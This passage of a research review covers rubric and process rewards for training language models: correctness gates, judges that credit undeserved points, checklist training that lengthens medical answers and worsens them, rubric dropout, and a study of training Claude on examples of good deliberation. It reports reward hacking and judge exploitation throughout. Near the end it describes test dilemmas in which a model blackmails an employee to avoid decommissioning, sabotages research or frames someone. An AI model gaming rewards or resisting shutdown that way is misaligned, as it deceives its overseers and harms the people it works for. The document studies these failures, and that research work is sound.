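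The same experiment shows a model learning to display deliberation. On AIME 2025, the model used 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution before training and 25.4 after training with a single rubric score. After that training, 48.1% of its solutions looped, for instance by starting again from step 1. Looping solutions were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the others, although harder problems may cause both looping and errors. Step-level credit cut looping to 26.5% and self-correction phrases to 14.8 per solution. Xie and colleagues say that their design removes the incentive to loop, but "reduces" would be more accurate given these figures. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on answers alone, so some of the increase in self-correction phrases may not come from the rubrics.

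### Making the score depend on the answer

Developers can prevent a model from earning points for attractive reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The simplest method is a gate, which counts the process score only if the answer is correct. They can also multiply the process score by the answer score, or discount the process score when it disagrees with the answers. The table below applies each rule to three invented solutions.

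| How the reward combines the scores | Right answer, reasoning scored 0.3 | Wrong answer, reasoning scored 0.9 | Wrong answer, reasoning scored 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process score alone | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Process score added to 1 for a right answer | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a discount for disagreement | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| The same, with a gate | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Process score multiplied by answer score | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

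Simply adding the scores ranks the right answer first here, but it still gives the polished wrong answer a far higher reward than the clumsy wrong one. On hard problems, every attempt may be wrong, and training would then reward only polish.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; method originally called Posterior-GRPO) tested a gated reward for reasoning in programming, where automatic tests show whether the code works. A trained grader scored the reasoning trace from 0 to 1, and the model being trained received that score only if its code passed every test. Without this gate, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while code quality stagnated, whereas with it the score rose slowly and the code improved. Average performance on programming problems was 54.9% when only working code and correct format were rewarded, and 58.5% when the gated score was added. On mathematics,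 the same approach raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%.

Given a better and a worse reasoning trace for the same programming problem, the grader picked the better one only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The gate probably made such a weak grader usable, because it let the grader affect only which of several working programs the policy tended to produce.

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared a strict gate, a softer one and no gate on multi-part mathematics problems. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers had a process score of at least 3 out of 5. Accuracy was 45.7% with the strict gate, 41.3% with the soft one and 39.1% without one. The order is as expected, but the test set had only 46 problems, so the gap between the strict gate and no gate is just three problems.

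Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, used a discount instead, for questions about images. Their grader scores the reasoning without considering whether the answer is correct. For each question, they compare its average score for attempts with right answers, *μ*<sub>c</sub>, with its average for attempts with wrong answers, *μ*<sub>w</sub>. If the wrong answers score higher, they multiply the process score by

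$$\gamma=e^{\mu_c-\mu_w}$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this factor never falls below 0.37. If wrong answers average 0.8 and right ones 0.6, the process score keeps 82% of its weight, even though it is higher for the wrong answers. The correction is mild, but the method also reduces the weight of all process scores as training goes on.

| Reward | Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images |
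|---|---|
| Answers only | 69.9% |
| Plus process score, at constant weight | 67.4% |
| Plus process score, faded out | 70.2% |
| Plus process score, faded out and discounted | 71.3% |

Adding the plain process score produced a worse model than rewarding answers alone did, both on this test and on four of the six others. Fading the score out recovered slightly more than the whole loss on this test, which agrees with the film-trailer experiment by Zhao, Cao and Hu. The discount added a further 1.1 points.

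*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that gating rewards on correctness ended reward hacking in one system, but warns that it fails if almost every attempt is wrong. Every reward is then zero, and the model learns nothing from its better attempts. Gating also leaves some incentive for display, because a policy can still get a higher reward by making a correct solution look more impressive.

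### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Models that grade answers, like models that write them, can give bad reasons for correct verdicts if their training rewards only the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs, rewarding it for matching experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader could earn the full reward for a correct score while inventing faults that the proof did not contain. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the stated faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The rated quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

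The policy trained with this grader later scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used many rounds of checking and revision to get that result, so training explains only part of the score. Still, the result shows that a process reward can work without an answer key, because the grader rewarded each proof by judging the argument itself.

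In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied judges on tasks closer to advice, including general conversation. Human experts had chosen the better of two responses and explained why. Wang and colleagues split each explanation into separate reasons and measured the share that a judge also gave, which they call rationale consistency. A judge that gave two of an expert's four reasons would score 0.5 on that case.

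In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response, partly because the first omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 made the same choice and gave three of their four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose correctly but gave none of those reasons. It praised the emoji and a heading that labelled the text as under 100 characters, without checking the length.

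The two models chose the better response about equally often overall, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure. A judge can have a sound reason that the expert left out, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of its reasons were bad. As with a policy, a judge's stated reasons may also differ from what caused its verdict.

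Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplied the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict. Rationale consistency rose to 37%, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone, and the judges became more accurate on two tests. Using one of these judges to train another model improved that model's creative writing by 7%. Better reasons evidently helped the judges make better choices, at least where experts had supplied both the reasons and the right choices.

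### What carries over to advice

Some steps in advice can be shown to be invalid. For example, a reply might tell the daughter that her father would have company at lunchtime in her house, when she wrote that she works in an office. It might also add up the cost of home help wrongly, or recommend the move for a reason that counts against it. A judge could penalise such errors, and a second judge could confirm they exist, much as Shao and colleagues did with proofs.

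A search for errors would find little wrong with Reply B, because it makes hardly any claims that could be false. It surveys everyone's interests and suggests talking them over. A proof that doesn't establish its conclusion is faulty for that reason alone, but advisers can reasonably disagree about whether Reply B should include a firm recommendation for the daughter.

Judges usually can't show that a reply weighed a consideration properly. Suppose one reply gives most weight to the father's wish to stay at home and another to the danger of a fire. Neither contains an invalid step, and two experienced social workers could disagree about which is better. Grading the steps constrains the answer in mathematics, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. When the question is what to advise, though, sound arguments can support either option, and in *MoReBench*, experts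 earned about the same scores when they argued for opposite conclusions.

Advice also has no correct answer to gate on. A developer could use people's preferences instead, as Wang and colleagues did, but the gate would then open for whatever raters like. Uesato and colleagues expected outcome rewards to be more dangerous outside mathematics because manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction. They recommend process feedback where no reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, as with the daughter's question. However, the studies that made process scores safer mostly used the kind of outcome measure that advice lacks.

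## What happens to advice trained against checklists?

Checklists let developers train a model on questions that have no answer key, and researchers have tried this with medical questions, science, general conversation and moral dilemmas. Almost all of these studies grade the final answer, not the private reasoning trace. No published study seems to have rewarded only the trace behind a piece of advice and then measured the advice separately. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest with a model for emotional support, but its reward covers the reply as well as the reasoning.

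### Gains on medical questions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked the model's answer against each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained another model on marks from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric.

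On HealthBench, the single-mark version scored up to 31% higher than the comparison model. This figure is relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. A model trained the same way on science questions gained up to 7% on GPQA. That gain is smaller but more reliable, because GPQA has an answer key.

Rubrics written for each question worked better than one fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise. Reference answers also helped. In a smaller experiment with HealthBench conversations, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric's author had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when the author had not. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and training with marks given without a rubric gave 23.9%. Nobody has a reference answer for the daughter's question, so a rubric for it would probably be less effective.

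The 31% may not reflect better advice. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also scored the HealthBench answers, so the model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. HealthBench is a weighted checklist, so a higher score means the answers covered more of the list. Some of the training questions were closer to an exam than to a consultation. One was how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in four hours, given his weight and blood values.

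### Points that a better judge would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether such gains remain when a different judge grades the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not affect the reward. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and the strong judge 92%.

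At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a model gains credit for two new criteria with weights 3 and 1, and the panel rejects only the first, the rate is 75%.

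| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new medical credit was undeserved by the end of training. The true share may be higher, because a single dissenting panel member keeps a criterion out of the count. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end. A more capable policy did not solve the problem, since policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

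Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the errors into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the daughter's case.

| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires daytime help and a way to pay for it, but the reply mentions only the help |
| Crediting a point that the answer only implies | 34.6% | The criterion requires saying that the father would still be alone at lunchtime, but the reply says only that moving him won't solve everything |
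| Accepting a related point instead of the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks what the father wants, but the reply discusses his dignity |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each type. A better judge reduces this problem considerably, but a policy can still exploit the same kinds of weakness.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

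A policy can also exploit the rubric itself, even if the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

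They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The drop in factual correctness is the most worrying, because a preference for short answers can't explain it.

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while their score on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not change the rubrics to test the cause.

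Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes, their model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, perhaps because the model that wrote those criteria could not predict the mistakes that mattered. The small rubric for the dementia case also favors what is easier to list, since all six of its criteria reward something that a reply includes.

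Training with the strong judge still did less damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one (this comparison uses a slightly different set of ratings from the one above). In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. Models, not doctors, produced all of these ratings, and the researchers trained each version only once.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

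*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures most directly what training against checklists does to advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its private reasoning switched off, on medical questions, using a weighted sum over criteria written for each case as the reward. They then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria that were also written for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training never used, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

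Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model's medical advice had improved.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters. A frightened parent might not have read that far, but the answer could still earn credit on a checklist because it contained the right advice.

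The damage also came early. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by step 300.

### Why a sum pays for easy points

If a policy meets criterion *i* with probability *p*, its expected reward under a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion adds to the score separately, so the model gains most from whichever probabilities are easiest to raise. In the daughter's rubric, suppose better judgment would raise the chance of identifying the deciding consideration (+3) from 30% to 40%, which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points on average. A habit of mentioning siblings (+1) might raise the chance of meeting that criterion from 20% to 100%, which adds 0.8 points and requires no judgment. The model can learn both, but the habit adds more points and is far easier to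 find.

The researchers showed that this incentive exists before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
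| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9. Harmless rewording changed the score by more than that, so the score barely reflected whether the key advice was there. An answer could lose its main recommendation, gain an unexplained medical term and end up with a much higher score. The other two columns show the researchers' proposed fix, which mostly removes the reward for naming items. But even with failure clauses, deleting the key advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points.

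### Testing length and the judge

The trained answers were four times as long, which could explain their poor appropriateness score. The researchers halved the maximum length during training, which made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. They conclude that length is not the cause. This is too strong, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average. The test does show that limiting length is a poor way to improve appropriateness.

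The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, but this did not help, and appropriateness was 25.3. This result matters for the dementia rubric because the natural way to make Reply A win would be to give the deciding consideration more weight. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose to only 28.4 because the model had learned little.

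Another copy of the model was trained to imitate answers from the same data collection, each the best of six attempts according to a rubric. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, so the questions themselves were not the problem. Using a rubric to choose among finished answers was evidently much safer than training a model to raise its rubric score.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge behind the main figures, agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another developer, scored the trained model at 14.4 and the untrained one at 33.7. The loss was 28 points with DeepSeek as the judge, but only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. All three judges scored the trained model lower, so the direction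 of the effect is more certain than its size.

Training did not make answers worse in every field. The researchers also asked two judges to compare trained and untrained models without a rubric, and scored all answers on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

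| Field | DeepSeek preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Conversation | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. Both judges clearly preferred the trained model for writing. For conversation, DeepSeek clearly preferred it, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it only slightly. The judges disagreed completely about science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but almost always contained redundant material. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length.

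The daughter's question is a conversation, but like many medical questions it depends on one decision. The type of rubric may matter more than the field. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much as adding a substantive passage, compared with 13% in conversation and 7% in writing. Criteria such as "considers siblings" also reward mentions, so a rubric for deliberation seems more likely to produce a result like the one in medicine than the one in writing. But the four fields differ in both tasks and rubrics, and the study can't separate their effects.

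### Counting criteria only in groups

The proposed repair, called ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for but stops paying for each one separately. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups that belong together.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
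4. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group, and the group's full weight counts only if the answer meets everything in it and the failure clause does not apply.

If *q* is 1 for a criterion that an answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the total weight of a group, the reward without failure clauses is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 0 if any criterion in the group fails, so an answer earns nothing for meeting only the easy criteria and gets the group's full weight once it meets all of them.

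One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria, which ProRubric reduced to four groups: recognising the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely examination and communicating clearly. An answer that presents the situation as not urgent fails the emergency group, however much it explains.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
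|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost in training with a weighted sum, but its score of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Its coverage was the highest among the methods without the extra criterion. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's medical answers to ProRubric's in 80% of decided comparisons, while DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's in about two-thirds. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a policy can increase its reward by adding material that completes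 another group. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters.

The details of the repair seem to matter less than no longer adding up scores for individual criteria. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness only to 34.5, a drop within the variation between training runs. A judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single overall score worked better than a weighted sum. A developer could reasonably try that simpler method first.

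The researchers argue that the medical criteria are not to blame, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. The results support both explanations. Regrouping the same criteria helped, but so did keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion. The new criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping. Some improvement was likely, because the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure. The training judge also applied it crudely, often marking it unmet just because an answer contained extra detail.

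### The daughter's replies, scored again

Grouped scoring reverses the result in the dementia case. Suppose one group, with a weight of 7, contains workable next steps, the father's wishes and the deciding consideration. The other group, with a weight of 4, contains siblings, the daughter's job and money, and the uncertain course of the illness.

| Scoring | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of single criteria | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
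| Group with the deciding consideration (7) | 7 | 0 |
| Group with the wider circumstances (4) | 0 | 4 |
| **Grouped total** | **7 of 11 (64%)** | **4 of 11 (36%)** |

Reply A keeps its 64% because it meets every item in the first group. Reply B loses the points for the father's wishes and the next steps because it never identifies the deciding factor.

The reversal depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the deciding consideration shared a group with siblings and with job and money, and the other three criteria formed the second group, Reply A would complete neither group and score 0. Reply B would complete the second and score 5 of 11. In medicine, the usual order of a consultation suggests which criteria belong together. Family decisions have no such standard, so whoever forms the groups decides which kind of reply scores higher.

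Grouping also does little to stop Reply B from gaining points by calling the father's dignity the most important consideration. If a judge accepts that sentence, Reply B again scores 11 of 11. A failure clause could void the group's points if the recommendation doesn't follow from the consideration the reply calls decisive. This would be sensible, since "talk openly with everyone" hardly follows from dignity, but the judge would have to recognise that, because advice has no correct answer that the points could depend on.

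### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum but made it less predictable. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a question's criteria and scores all replies to that question on the rest, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time.

Dropping half of the daughter's six criteria leaves three, and there are 20 possible sets of three. Reply A would win under 8 of them, Reply B would win under 10, and the other 2 would be ties. Reply B always wins under the full rubric, so training with dropout would still favour Reply B, but only slightly.

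Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score their answers to other medical and science questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table shows Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, late in training.

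| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

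Dropout needs no extra computation and helped in nearly every case, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse score than dropping none, and a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most did worse still.

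Similar criteria weaken the effect, because when one is removed, another can still reward the same phrase. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved scores further at every model size.

The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would gain little from dropout. That moment is hard to recognise because the training judge's score keeps rising. The stronger judge could identify it but costs about 20 times as much per word. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric. When this difference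 stops shrinking, the policy has stopped learning to write such answers unprompted. In all four of their main training runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The dropout results are also about coverage, because the stronger judge used checklists too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell sharply within 50 steps, long before coverage peaked in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Stopping training when coverage peaks may therefore be too late to preserve the quality of the advice.

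### Training on a rubric for deliberation

The medical rubrics mostly reward facts and recommendations. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the moral dilemmas and rubrics of *MoReBench*, which reward deliberation itself. The judge was a very small model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, which it matched 87% of the time on these dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, the most successful training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.44 to 0.69.

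Models can learn to satisfy such rubrics. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the recommendations improved, but they published summaries of six replies to one dilemma. In it, a fashion brand has offered a blogger career opportunities in exchange for a positive review of a dress that turns out to be poor. All six replies, from models trained with three methods, described the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately. Zhang and colleagues call this "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity".

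That recommendation may well be right, and six good advisers might agree on it. The published example also doesn't include replies from the untrained models, so it can't show that training produced the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also compared high-scoring replies to other dilemmas and found them more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. They infer that good moral reasoning converges on a few appropriate frameworks. A simpler explanation is that a reply that surveys every consideration and then compromises will meet the most rubric criteria, whatever the dilemma.

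### From answers to traces

These results extend only partly to rewards on private traces. A weighted sum rewards easy points whether the judge reads a trace or an answer, and the judge can make the same errors with either. So a policy rewarded for its trace would probably also learn to mention more people and considerations than necessary.

The effect on the user could be quite different from that in medicine, where much of the harm came from answers that buried urgent advice under other material. The daughter never reads the trace, so padding it need not make the reply harder to use. The reply might not change at all, and the reward would then improve only the trace's score. The reply might also improve, if any of the extra considerations mattered.

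Some evidence from mathematics suggests that rewarding only the trace can improve answers. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded only for traces that met criteria it had proposed itself, not for correct answers. Its accuracy on competition problems still rose steadily. With random scores, accuracy did not improve and sometimes dropped suddenly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also takes its main examples of rewards on reasoning steps from mathematics, programming and similar tasks.

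Work on emotional support is closer to advice, but it does not isolate the effect of rewarding the trace. *Empathy-R1* (2025) rewards a model if its trace contains four required parts, regardless of their content, while a separate grader scores the reply. *CARE* (2025) also rewards the trace's format, along with a plan that matches the support strategy recorded for that conversation. The recorded strategy is an answer key for that one step.

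PEER grades the content of the trace more fully. The model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy before it replies. Each correct step earns 0.5 points, for up to 1.5 in total, and a reply at least as good as a reference earns another 0.5. A complete format adds 1 point. Wang and colleagues report that the trained model's replies were more empathetic than those of other models. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for reasoning, because the model was also trained on new example conversations and rewarded for its replies.

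They designed a single judge to read the steps and the reply together, because separate judges can contradict each other. One might give full marks to a trace that calls for comfort while the other gives full marks to a reply full of practical advice. The same could happen in the daughter's case if the trace correctly notes that her father would still be alone at lunchtime and the reply recommends that he move in next month.

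## Can a model learn better judgment from examples of good deliberation?

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate texts in which good reasoning leads to a sensible conclusion, instead of rewarding it for reasoning that looks good. The strongest evidence that such examples can change what a model does, and not only how it writes, comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). This study by Anthropic researchers measured how often a model misbehaved when it had a motive and an opportunity.

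### Good conduct with and without reasons

The three tests are fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. In the other two, the system can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the misaligned action in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

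Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge, the assistant resisted the temptation. After training on these transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of runs.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and deleted the instructions before training. The best set of instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only transcripts with correct behaviour, but this time the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

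The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, so the improvement must come from something else in the text. It is less clear that deliberation itself was the cause. In a published excerpt from the first set, the assistant already analyses the situation, lists its goals and describes its "decision process" before it refuses to sabotage a rival system. In the excerpt from the second set, it considers its opposition to deception, the rule against falsifying records and the unfairness of the measure the company will use to judge it. Both excerpts show deliberation, but more of it concerns ethics in the second. Two excerpts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the experiment mostly compared different reasons for good behaviour, rather than testing whether giving reasons works better than giving none.

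The untrained model also deliberated before it misbehaved. In one run that ended in blackmail, it called the threat "an ethical gray area", noted that the stakes were high and went ahead because decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its goal. After training on a third dataset, made of advice to users, a model in the same situation considered five options. It accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it and had the right to change their priorities. The second text is longer, but the important change is that the model gave less weight to its own survival.

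### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can improve the score without improving much else. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that closely resembled a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

The advice dataset was meant to avoid this problem. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude produced the examples in several steps:

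1. It derived principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.
2. It invented situations that would test each principle and wrote a user's message for each one.
3. It rewrote the messages to make them better and more realistic.
4. It answered them, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
5. A new instance of Claude read each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

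| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' messages | – | 2% |
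| Advice, without rewriting the answers | – | 19% |

The advice dataset worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. (Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice dataset reduced the rate to zero, but their other figures imply about 1%.) The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. This is impressive because training only on advice changed the model's own conduct, without any examples of an AI system resisting the temptation to act badly.

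The last row makes the result harder to interpret. The original answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and presumably already sounded thoughtful, but training on them barely helped. Rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have corrected bad recommendations or removed excuses for evading oversight. Kutasov and colleagues did not test these changes separately. To isolate the effect of deliberation, they would have to rewrite the reasons for each recommendation without changing the recommendation itself.

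### What the advice was like

In one example, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, the user is in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the user asks what the threshold should be.

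The assistant declines to give a number. It asks why the earlier response caused a blackout, and points out that the approval process may be the real bottleneck, so the threshold could stay where it is. It also proposes separate rules for easily reversed defences. Finally, it suggests that the user work through some scenarios with technical, operations and risk managers.

Parts of this answer resemble Reply A to the daughter, because it looks for the fact the decision depends on. But the refusal to name a threshold and the suggestion to talk to everyone involved are closer to Reply B. An engineer might find the answer very useful or evasive. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure this, since they were interested in the model's own conduct, not the quality of its advice, so their results can't show that a model trained on these examples would advise the daughter any better than before.

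The example also recommends keeping people in control of important decisions, and the honeypots test whether a model respects people's decisions about the model itself. Learning that respect from the example requires generalisation, but less than learning good judgment about a father with dementia from cybersecurity advice.

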